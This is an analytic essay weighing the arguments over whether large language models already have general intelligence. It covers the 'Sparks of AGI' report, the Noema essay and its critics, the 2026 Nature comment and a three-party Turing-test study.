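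He also rejected the common demand that a general intelligence cope optimally with any environment. People don't meet that standard either, since even a small change in their surroundings can confuse them for a week. Goertzel and Pennachin had made a similar point.

### Four demonstrations

**The unicorn.** At first Bubeck suspected that GPT-4's good answers came from somewhere on the internet. His three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, and one night he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for making figures in mathematical papers. A TikZ drawing is a list of shapes with their positions and sizes. The picture was crude, but it had a unicorn's parts, such as a horn and a tail. It changed Bubeck's mind, because he was sure that nobody had put something as odd as a TikZ unicorn online.

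The team made the same request three times over a month, and the drawings became more sophisticated, according to Down To Earth's *Artificial intelligence GPT-4 shows sparks of common sense, human-like reasoning, finds Microsoft*. The magazine presents this as a way to tell learning from memorisation, but the improvement doesn't distinguish the two, because a model could also produce better drawings by having memorised more.

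A follow-up test was more informative. *A test of artificial intelligence*, a Nature feature by Eisenstein, describes how the researchers heavily altered the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the unicorn whole again. GPT-4 had to work out which shape was the head, then where the horn belonged and at what angle, and it succeeded. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". The test makes it hard to believe that GPT-4 was reciting a stored drawing. But it was a single example, and a stronger test would have repeated the task with dozens of objects and counted the failures.

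Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested putting the book at the bottom and the eggs on top of it in three spaced rows. The laptop would go next, screen down and keyboard up, to provide a flat surface for the next layer. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* reported that the instructions for the nail included making sure it was clean and straight. ChatGPT had suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail when given the same puzzle.

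Spreading the load over nine eggs is a clever idea, and the comparison shows real progress between models. The answer is also a little strange, since the laptop fits "snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs" while lying on top of them. One good answer can't show whether GPT-4 had a working model of weight and balance or had combined written advice about fragile objects. Varying the items would have helped, for example by replacing the eggs with tennis balls, which roll but don't break.

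One of the team's first requests to GPT-4 was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The result astonished Bubeck. *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial* calls it less impressive, because the proof is a classic that must appear many times in the training data, so GPT-4 only had to turn it into verse.

A less familiar proof led to an argument in the comments under that review. It concerned a function g for which every number x has a partner y such that g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. At one point GPT-4 needed to show that if g(x) is greater than x², then g(y) must be less than y². Written out in full, the step goes like this:

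1. Suppose instead that g(y) is at least y².
2. Then g(x) + g(y) is greater than x² + y².
3. But x² + y² is at least 2xy, because the difference between them is (x − y)², and a square is never negative.
4. So g(x) + g(y) is greater than 2xy, which contradicts the condition on x and y.

GPT-4 left out the middle of this argument and got one symbol wrong. Bubeck's team had called the proof correct, but one commenter called the step nonsense. After others supplied the missing lines, the commenter retracted that and called the proof incomplete. The commenter still wondered whether GPT-4 had skipped an easy step or had simply stated the contradiction it needed, which can't be determined from the printed proof.

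The same commenter suggested a better test, in which every problem has two versions, one true and one made false by a slight change, and the model must give a proof or a counterexample. A model that only imitates the look of a proof would tend to "prove" the false version too.

GPT-4 could not look anything up or run a calculator by itself, so the team told it that it could write commands such as SEARCH or CALC and would receive the results. It used them when a question called for them. Bubeck said it could even use a newly invented tool described to it in plain English. This is in-context learning, which is closer to what the founders of the AGI field wanted than any amount of stored knowledge. The reviewer thought the set-up was leading, since a model that has just read a list of commands is likely to write one.

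GPT-4 also failed to adapt when the team gave it text functions that worked in reverse. It used them as if they were the normal ones. For example, if a function counts from the end of a word, asking for letter 1 of "spark" returns k, but a user who ignores the description will expect s. In one exchange, GPT-4 reported the reversed behaviour as an error. Remembered habits don't help when a familiar rule is reversed, so this small failure is some of the report's best evidence about the limits of GPT-4's flexibility.

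### Failures in planning and arithmetic

The "Sparks" report devotes a section to GPT-4's lack of planning. In Bubeck's favourite example, the user gives GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks it to change one digit to get a particular new result, such as 591. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7, which is too much, but changing the 7 to an 8 adds the required 3. A person tries such options mentally before answering. GPT-4 chose a digit more or less at random, said it would work, and then made further mistakes to justify its choice.

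Bubeck and his colleagues blamed the way a language model writes. GPT-4 produced its answer word by word, so it could not try an idea in a separate draft and discard it. Once it had written a wrong guess, the most natural continuation was often a defence of that guess.

The "Sparks" paper reports that GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out its steps. One problem was 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. To answer immediately, the model had to produce 41,170 without writing any intermediate results. When asked for all the steps, it could first write 13,224 and 27,946 and then add them. With that instruction, accuracy rose to 100 percent for problems using numbers from 1 to 40, and to 90 percent for numbers from 1 to 200.

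This suggests a narrower problem than an inability to plan. The reviewer proposed that GPT-4 could not carry out steps that weren't written in its context, the text it was working on. The two explanations lead to different predictions about later models. A different kind of system is needed if generating text word by word rules out planning, but training a model to write out more steps may be enough if it only needs them written down.

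The team asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last sentence used the words of the first in reverse order, and it failed to choose a first sentence that would still be grammatical in reverse. They took this as another failure of planning, but the reviewer suspected that GPT-4 had trouble with the idea of "reverse", which would also explain its trouble with the reversed functions.

GPT-4 also failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle and sometimes made up facts. When asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck also considered discovering new knowledge a clear limit, and said that proving a theorem no human could prove would be an unambiguous demonstration.

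### Objections and replies

Critics objected most often to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the report an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches" and pointed out that its introduction described the approach as subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois said the report showed interesting phenomena but then made "some really over-the-top claims".

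Selected examples don't show how many attempts were made. A model that solved only a third of a hundred hard puzzles would still produce more than thirty successes, enough for a long and impressive report. Bubeck's team deserve credit for printing failures too, but readers can't calculate a success rate from the published examples. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, acknowledged that the model's behaviour was not always consistent.

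Selected examples can also make a model look less capable than it is. Konstantine Arkoudas, an AI researcher at the firm Dyania Health, concluded from GPT-4's poor results on 21 problems that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". Those failures show that GPT-4 was unreliable. His conclusion is much stronger, because it requires that none of the model's apparent successes, including the repaired unicorn, involved reasoning.

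Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had used. An outsider who failed to reproduce a result therefore couldn't tell whether the original was a fluke or the model had changed. OpenAI's secrecy about the training data also made it hard to check whether GPT-4 had already seen a task in training.

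The team's employer had a financial interest in GPT-4, as the review noted in its first sentence. That interest matters more when outsiders can't repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make an exchange with GPT-4 false. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the report in a note to its complaint that AI firms constantly describe AGI as months or weeks away. The citation is a poor fit because Bubeck's team was describing a model that already existed.

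The report's definition of intelligence comes from the 1994 statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class. The statement defended the book's claim that differences in average IQ between racial groups may be partly genetic, which mainstream science now regards as discredited. Gottfredson had sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't respond. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, counted only ten experts in measurement among the signatories.

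The definition's history undermines any suggestion that it represented a consensus, though the sentence Bubeck's team used does not mention race, and GPT-4's successes and failures would be the same under another definition. The team also adopted the psychologists' wording without using their methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to research on testing people, where the term has a statistical meaning.

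Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imaginations. This supports the critics' view of the title but doesn't affect the evidence.

Bubeck had a more substantial reply to the complaint that language models need far more text than any human reads. He compared training to evolution rather than to one person's education, because it draws on the experience of millions or billions of people. In his view, the amount of text doesn't show that GPT-4 was a slow learner, just as the length of human evolution doesn't show that a child is. This is a fair point about learning speed, but skill-acquisition efficiency also depends on prior knowledge, wherever it came from.

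Bubeck also described a controlled experiment with small networks, which is better evidence of transfer than the demonstrations. His group trained one network only on systems of equations with three variables and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first network could solve new three-variable systems but not systems with four or five variables, while the second could solve all of them. He thought the varied data had forced the second network to find more general principles. The experiment isolates the effect of the additional text, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4, but it can't show that the same thing happened in a much larger model.

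### What later models changed

Later models overcame many of these failures. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* (2026), Bubeck and his colleague Ernest Ryu said models had progressed from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad and research mathematics in two years. Olympiad problems need much more planning than changing one digit in a sum. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4 and about 70 percent for human experts.

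Much of the progress in mathematics came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models still generate text one token at a time, so the reviewer's diagnosis has held up better than the suspicion that planning might require something beyond next-word prediction. Memory and learning have changed less, because the standard design still relies on other software to carry information between sessions.

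Bubeck has since moved to OpenAI, which made GPT-4, according to Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. He presents mathematics as a key test on the road to AGI, which suggests he thinks full AGI has not yet been reached. He has also continued the unicorn test. In December 2025 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman praised the progress shown by Bubeck's latest example, from GPT-5.2, according to Blockchain News' *Unicorn Eval 5.2 Demonstrates Advancements in AI Model Evaluation* (2025). By then the TikZ unicorn was famous, so it could no longer be assumed to be absent from models' training data.

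## The 2023 argument that language models are already general

Bubeck's team had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped most of that caution in their Noema magazine essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. The essay is an argument about how to classify models already in wide use, such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, and contains no new experiments.

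### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence comes in degrees along several dimensions, so it calls for a scorecard rather than a yes or no.
2. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers chose for it, while a general one also does tasks they never thought of.
3. Frontier models (the most advanced models of the day) do well on five such dimensions.
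4. Their flaws, such as invented citations and wrong sums, don't cancel their generality. Fixing every flaw, including those people share, would take a superintelligence.
5. So these models already have the most important parts of AGI, and people will eventually recognise them as its first true examples.

| Dimension | What the essay credits the models with |
|---|---|
| Topics | Covering anything that people have written about online |
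| Tasks | Answering questions, summarising, translating, explaining, making decisions, calling on other software |
| Modalities | Handling text and images, sometimes sound and video, and "in principle" any sense or movement |
| Languages | Conversing in dozens of languages, and translating between pairs with no example translations |
| Instructability | Taking on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt |

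The first four rows are mostly about breadth, and the words "in principle" make the third a forecast rather than an achievement. Instructability, the essay's name for in-context learning, matters more. One sample prompt defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. A model that answers correctly, with "love" and "hate" for example, has followed a definition that may not have been in its training data.

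Premise 2 also rules out some other candidates for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that even multitask learning gives only narrow intelligence, because engineers picked the tasks. By that standard, Gato was narrow even though it was trained on 604 tasks.

The first two premises are hard to reconcile, because if general intelligence is a matter of degree, it's odd to say that the models crossed a threshold. The essay includes an argument against thresholds from the researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who showed that apparent jumps in ability can come from how it is scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. It then scores p⁵, which is 3 percent when p is 0.5, 33 percent when p is 0.8 and 77 percent when p is 0.95. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump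 in the score. Both premises can still be true if the threshold concerns which tasks a system can attempt and the degrees concern how well it does them. But then crossing the threshold doesn't show much about how well a system does those tasks, whereas the essay claims that the models "can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that someone can score.

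### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. Unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer, ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. Modern computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC was already general. In the same way, they argue, later AI will improve on GPT-4 without being the first to be general.

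The comparison illustrates premise 4, but ENIAC's generality was of a different kind because it followed from the design. A machine that can loop and branch can carry out any calculation, given enough memory and time, so nobody had to test ENIAC on a sample of tasks to know it was general. There is no such proof for GPT-4, only a long list of things it did. The essay does cite mathematical results about neural networks, for instance that a suitable stack of them can perform the same calculations as any computer program. Those results concern what some network could do with the right weights, and they don't establish whether training gave a particular model those weights.

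The flaws also differ, because a slow computer still reaches the right answer, while a chatbot that invents a court case has failed at legal research. A chatbot that fails at enough tasks is less general.

### Why predicting text might be enough

The essay has to explain why training a network on one task should produce so many abilities. Agüera y Arcas gives the explanation at more length in the introduction to his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera and MIT Press). In 2015 his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for Gboard, the keyboard on Android phones. Some predictions are trivial, such as the word after "Humpty", and a program that counts which words follow which can make them. Others are hard. In one of his examples, a shipping container can hold either 436 twelve-packs or 240 packs of 24, and the model has to fill in which is better. Multiplying gives 5,232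 items against 5,760, so the larger packs are better. Another sentence asks for the height of Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies. A third concerns a woman who hasn't gone outside since her dog died, and stops before revealing what her friends decided to do. To finish it sensibly, the model has to guess what the friends think she is feeling.

Any exam question in words can be rewritten as a blank to fill in. Next-word prediction therefore includes every task that someone can do at a keyboard, which covers most office work but not physical tasks such as folding laundry. Researchers had long known this and called text prediction "AI-complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving the whole problem of AI. They took that as a reason to doubt that text prediction could be done properly. Agüera y Arcas shared that doubt until 2021, when he started staying up late to chat with LaMDA,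 a large Google language model.

Perfect prediction would logically require arithmetic, general knowledge and some grasp of other people's minds. But no model predicts perfectly, and he admits that easy blanks outnumber hard ones, so a model could predict quite well without learning to multiply. Whether training instils the harder skills is therefore an empirical question. As evidence, he told MIT's Poggio Lab in a 2026 interview that LaMDA could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept that the user had just defined. This evidence is anecdotal, like Bubeck's, but it is relevant to whether models learn those skills.

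Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), a group of cognitive scientists, were less sure that prediction teaches so much. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, they distinguish formal linguistic competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is using language to reason, inform or persuade, as when working out which pack size to ship. They thought next-word prediction lets a model master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, where results were patchy. More text improved functional skills less consistently than formal ones, and developers had turned to extra methods such as training on human feedback, so the models in the Noema essay were not trained on prediction alone. Mahowald and colleagues grant, however, that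 people put a great deal of knowledge and reasoning into words, and that a model can learn it from there.

### "AGI-complete" and the human brain

In 2026, Agüera y Arcas called language "AGI-complete", borrowing a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method that solves it can be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. Musser adds that current models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly, so language gives them access to abilities they lack.

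Brain scans, like the patients who lose language but can still do mathematics, suggest that language and reasoning are separate in people. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of brain areas that responds when someone hears, reads or produces sentences, but not when the same person does arithmetic, follows a logical argument or reads computer code. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites recent evidence of a separate brain network for abstract formal reasoning.

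Not everyone accepts such a clean split. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with worse language impairments also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, which consist of visual patterns. Difficult reasoning may depend on language, or larger strokes may damage more of the brain and so impair both abilities.

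Agüera y Arcas's answer, that LLMs have no clean separation of this sort, has become harder to defend. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five LLMs for the circuit behind each of ten tasks. A circuit is a small part of the network that can do the task even when researchers disable the rest. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language module. Still, a circuit for one formal task did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones.

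Later work found more structure in the models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks in four domains, with each domain tied to a different network in the human brain. The models used substantially overlapping circuits for tasks that share a brain network in people, and largely distinct neurons for tasks that don't. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment on 18 models in which disabling language-selective units hurt language scores far more than disabling random units.

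This weakens his explanation more than his conclusion. If a model trained on text develops separate machinery for reasoning, it has learned more than language, as "AGI-complete" would predict. Futurism reports that Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, uses the human evidence to argue that LLMs can't become intelligent because language isn't the same as intelligence. The evidence can't support that conclusion, which would follow only if an LLM could learn nothing from text beyond the functions of the brain's language network.

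The split between language and thought is a reason not to infer intelligence from fluency. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree, and call the habit of doing so the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone who should be.

### Four reasons for reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig spend much of the Noema essay on why most commentators wouldn't call the models AGI. They offer four reasons: "healthy" scepticism about metrics, ideological commitment to other theories, devotion to human exceptionalism, and concern about the economy.

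The point about metrics is a substantive argument, and they largely concede it. Someone who passes a law exam usually has many related skills, whereas developers may have tuned a model narrowly to that type of question. They accept that the models weren't qualified to be lawyers or doctors. The concession somewhat weakens their own case, because premise 3 also depends on test performance.

Under the heading "Ideological commitment," Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute a motive to people such as Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus, who doubt that a network can reason without explicit symbols and rules. But the section also contains one of the essay's best arguments, which separates two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive critic says that an AGI must pass the test *and* be built in a certain way. An empirical critic predicts that a system built in the wrong way won't pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig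 reply to the first that the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should fix it. They reply to the second that a pass disproves the prediction. This works well against anyone who insists on symbols for their own sake, but it doesn't address Bach's complaint about how much text and computing power the models need, because a test score doesn't measure the resources used to achieve it.

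The charge of human exceptionalism is also mostly about critics' motives. It comes with a sound argument that consciousness is a separate issue, because learning more about a model's inner life would not change how well it does any task. That answers people who think an AGI must have feelings, but not those who think the model does the tasks badly.

The economic reason is almost entirely a claim about why skeptics hold their view. The essay links the description of AI as "neither artificial nor intelligent" to economic insecurity. That may be correct, but people who worry about their jobs can still be right about GPT-4.

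Agüera y Arcas still looks to researchers' motives to explain why they deny general intelligence. He told the Poggio Lab that he finds the denial "extremely confusing" and suggested, "a little cynically", that researchers may be invested in being exceptional themselves. He is a Google vice president, so one could also say that he has a stake in believing that AGI has arrived. In the same interview he conceded that long-term memory remains unsolved, and that letting models read longer inputs hasn't replaced it. Bubeck gave the lack of memory as a reason not to call GPT-4 AGI, but Agüera y Arcas applies the label despite it. His use of the label isn't entirely consistent. The summary of an essay by Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, describes AGI as something that "may arrive" through societies of agents, which suggests that it isn't already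 here.

### Marcus and Davis on reliability

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), accusing the essay of lowering the standard for AGI. The year before, Marcus had consulted Goertzel and Legg while preparing a proposed bet with Elon Musk, and had defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The models of 2023 couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, even though their training text presumably explained all three. They also made things up in biographies. Marcus and Davis asked Legg about the essay, and they took his answer as confirmation that his Google colleagues had lowered the standard.

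An unreliable system could count as AGI under Goertzel's distinction between generality and degree, but not under Marcus's definition. Under either, the essay's claim of competence at "pretty much any" information task is wrong if Marcus and Davis are right about even a few of the common tasks they list, which include summarising, writing factual prose, checking whether a claim is true and understanding a whole book.

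Legg had also co-written *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which takes a middle position. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but say that it must be paired with a measure of performance. A "Competent AGI" has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged that the leading chatbots did this for short essays and simple coding but not for most tasks, and classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI", the level of an unskilled person or slightly better. On that scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right to call the models AGI but should have specified "Emerging".

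Some of the examples in the reply are out of date, since models that can do research mathematics no longer struggle with five-digit multiplication. The demand for reliability still applies because it didn't depend on any particular calculation.

Marcus and Davis also call it illogical to announce that the "most important parts" of AGI exist, because nobody can know which parts matter most before someone has built the whole. This is a good point, though it weakens their own guess that AGI is probably a few paradigm shifts away. They add that inventions often find unplanned uses. Graphics chips turned out to be good for training neural networks, and the Web for shopping, and neither is an AGI. The chip example is a good answer to the ENIAC comparison, because it shows that a machine can be general-purpose without being intelligent. It is a weaker answer to the point about instructability, because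 a graphics chip needs a programmer for each new use, while a language model can often take on a new task from a one-sentence instruction.

Their last objection is that if LLMs were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, whereas in 2023 robotics, planning and game playing mostly relied on other methods. But a general system can be worse than a specialised one at a particular task, just as people are worse than calculators at arithmetic. The observation is also less accurate now that DeepMind builds its robot controllers and game-playing agents on Gemini.

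The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In another post from 2023, Marcus says that what makes intelligence general is "the ability to cope with new things". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also base their argument on novel tasks. They disagree about whether the models were coping with anything new, and neither side could check, because the developers kept the training data secret. A reader commenting on the reply asked how anyone could know that the models hadn't been trained on those tasks. Marcus has kept to this position. In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answered a new argument for AGI in Nature by saying that high benchmark scores are not real-world flexibility.

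### Bender and Hanna on the missing definition

In the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (2023) reject the whole question. They complain that the essay never defines general intelligence and only contrasts it with the narrow kind. The essay appeals to the "everyday meanings" of the two words, which Bender calls a cop-out. She adds that asking why people are reluctant to acknowledge AGI presupposes that it exists. The essay gives four reasons for this reluctance, none of which is that the claim might be false.

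The complaint about the definition is largely fair. The five dimensions are criteria of a sort, but without thresholds, no one can use them to determine when a system has become an AGI. The appeal to everyday meaning is more defensible than it sounds, because the technical meaning was loose from the start, but it leaves out the early texts' emphasis on learning.

Bender's more interesting objection is that the listed tasks are really all one task. Whether the model is answering questions, telling stories, summarising or giving customer support, it takes in a string of text and produces a likely continuation. People then interpret the output as a summary or an explanation, so in her view the essay credits the model with meaning that those people supplied. Agüera y Arcas also thinks that the tasks are all one task, but he concludes that this task must be enormously rich.

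Bender is right that a vague label such as "making decisions" leaves readers to imagine the successes. But some successes don't depend on the reader's interpretation, such as whether a program runs or whether a model answers 5,232 when asked for 436 × 12.

She and Hanna also put the burden of proof on those who make the extraordinary claim, and say that critics don't have to propose a better test. That seems reasonable, but they go too far in adding that a machine for everything is untestable by definition. Nobody can test a machine on every task, but its performance on unexpected tasks is still informative, just as an exam can be informative without asking a student every possible question.

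### Sloan's plain reading

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan revived the argument in January 2026 in a shorter, more cheerful essay, *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026). He takes "General" to be the key word. Earlier landmarks such as AlexNet, which classified images, and AlphaGo, which played Go, each did one thing, while language models do a great many, so he calls them AGI. He dates AGI's arrival to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and imagines showing the paper's authors a laptop connected to the models of 2026. He has no doubt that they would call what they saw AGI. Perhaps they would, but this tests the models against what people expected in 2020, and those expectations may have been too low.

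He is open about a second motive. As long as AGI remains imminent, companies can keep asking for more money and electricity to reach it. If everyone agrees that it has arrived, companies have to answer for the technology they have already deployed. That may be a good reason to want AGI declared, but it isn't evidence that AGI has arrived.

Sloan also proposes "Robin's Razor", a rule that anyone who is distinguishing between kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. The rule would settle the debate by excluding its main question, whether broad competence is the same as the ability to learn new things. Yet Sloan draws a useful distinction of this kind himself. He writes that the models have a prodigious "immediate" generality, while a diligent person has an "eventual" one. A person can solve some unfamiliar puzzles in a few minutes, while a big model keeps working on them.

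## The 2026 argument in Nature from the best explanation

On February 2, 2026, soon after Sloan's essay, *Nature* published an invited comment by four professors at the University of California San Diego. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen on linguistics and computer science, and David Danks on philosophy and data science. The Noema essay had argued mostly from the range of tasks that language models can do. The *Nature* comment adds a reason to infer intelligence from what a model does. People credit one another with intelligence because it best explains how they behave, and Chen and colleagues argue that the same rule should apply to machines.

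### What general intelligence does not require

The 2026 argument in *Nature* starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It then requires enough breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. The philosopher Feser (2026) quotes the passage on breadth and depth in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. The argument sets no exact threshold and relies instead on the clear cases of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. This definition covers range and level of performance, but not how a system acquired its abilities or how fast it learns.

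Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, lists four things that it does not require. A general intelligence need not be perfect, since few people know everything even in their own speciality. It need not be universal, since nobody can do every cognitive task. People can't, for example, control eight arms independently as an octopus can. It need not work like a human brain, or surpass people as a superintelligence would.

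These exclusions answer some bad objections, but they don't specify what general intelligence does require. Feser imagines someone who calls a stone intelligent and, when told that stones can't speak or reason, replies that intelligence needn't resemble ours. The definition does rule out the stone, because it requires breadth and depth. Feser has a better point about the word "cognitive", which the definition depends on but leaves unexplained. If a cognitive task is simply one that takes intelligence, the definition is circular.

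The argument also assumes that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it as too remote from most discussion of AI, but some AI researchers have raised similar doubts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept. A reply on a philosopher's blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and therefore answers the title question yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction robots.

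### Three tiers of evidence

No single test settles the matter for Chen and colleagues, so they arrange the evidence in three increasingly demanding tiers, which Johnson summarises:

| Tier | What it asks for | Do LLMs meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
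| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not needed |

The argument doesn't require the superhuman tier, because hardly anyone makes revolutionary discoveries and people still count as generally intelligent. This is consistent, but it means the case depends mostly on the expert tier, since adequate conversation is little evidence of depth.

The tiers work better for people than for machines. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also hold a conversation and plan a shopping trip, so one result is evidence of many other abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the assumption behind such tiers, that intelligences can be ranked along a single line. A machine may do well on a high tier and badly on a lower one, and the best-known experiment on the lowest tier includes an example.

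### How GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran that experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* and first released results in March 2025. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment.) A judge chatted by text with a hidden person and a hidden program at once, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The first two rounds involved 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A later round, with 205 new participants, allowed 15 minutes.

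Some models received only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others also received a persona. Dolan (2026) describes the persona in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the judge picked the program as the human. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, served as a baseline.

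| Program | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | – | 21 | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23 | 17 |

A program that nobody could tell from a person would score 50, because the judges would be guessing. GPT-4.5's score of 73 means that it fitted the judges' idea of a person better than real people did, not that it was more intelligent than the people it competed with. Judges mostly made small talk and tended to trust partners who made typing errors or didn't know things.

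The lower scores show that the test doesn't measure general problem-solving ability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write essays and working programs and ELIZA couldn't. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given the persona, although its weights were the same. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

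The experiment supports the modest claim in the lowest tier, because GPT-4.5 kept up an adequate unscripted conversation with a stranger who was trying to catch it out. The experiment gives little support to the larger claim of general intelligence.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

An inference to the best explanation starts from some facts, compares the hypotheses that could explain them, and accepts the one that explains them best. For example, if a driver left the headlights on overnight, and now the dashboard is dim and the car won't start, the driver concludes that the battery is flat. The conclusion isn't certain, and a better explanation would overturn it.

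Chen and colleagues say that people judge one another's intelligence in this way, using evidence that accumulates from conversation and solved problems, without looking inside anyone's head to check for understanding. They conclude, in a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "The same applies to artificial systems." They add that people credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have provided.

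The parallel can be tested with a little probability theory:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour if intelligent) / P(behaviour if not)

People expect a stranger to be intelligent before they speak, because strangers have human brains and grew up among people. Weak evidence is then enough to confirm it. There is no such prior reason to expect intelligence from a new kind of machine, so the same conclusion requires stronger evidence.

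How strongly a right answer suggests reasoning rather than recall depends on what the test-taker has already seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student who can reason about a subject would get a hard exam question right 80 percent of the time, while one who relied only on remembered answers would do so 1 percent of the time, because few people memorise thousands of solutions. A right answer then multiplies the odds of reasoning by 80. A model whose training text contains millions of solved problems might succeed by recall alone 40 percent of the time, so the same answer would multiply the odds by only 2. If the question is entirely new and recall would succeed just 2 percent of the time, the factor rises to 40. The inference can therefore work for machines, but it needs more evidence and much newer questions than it does for people.

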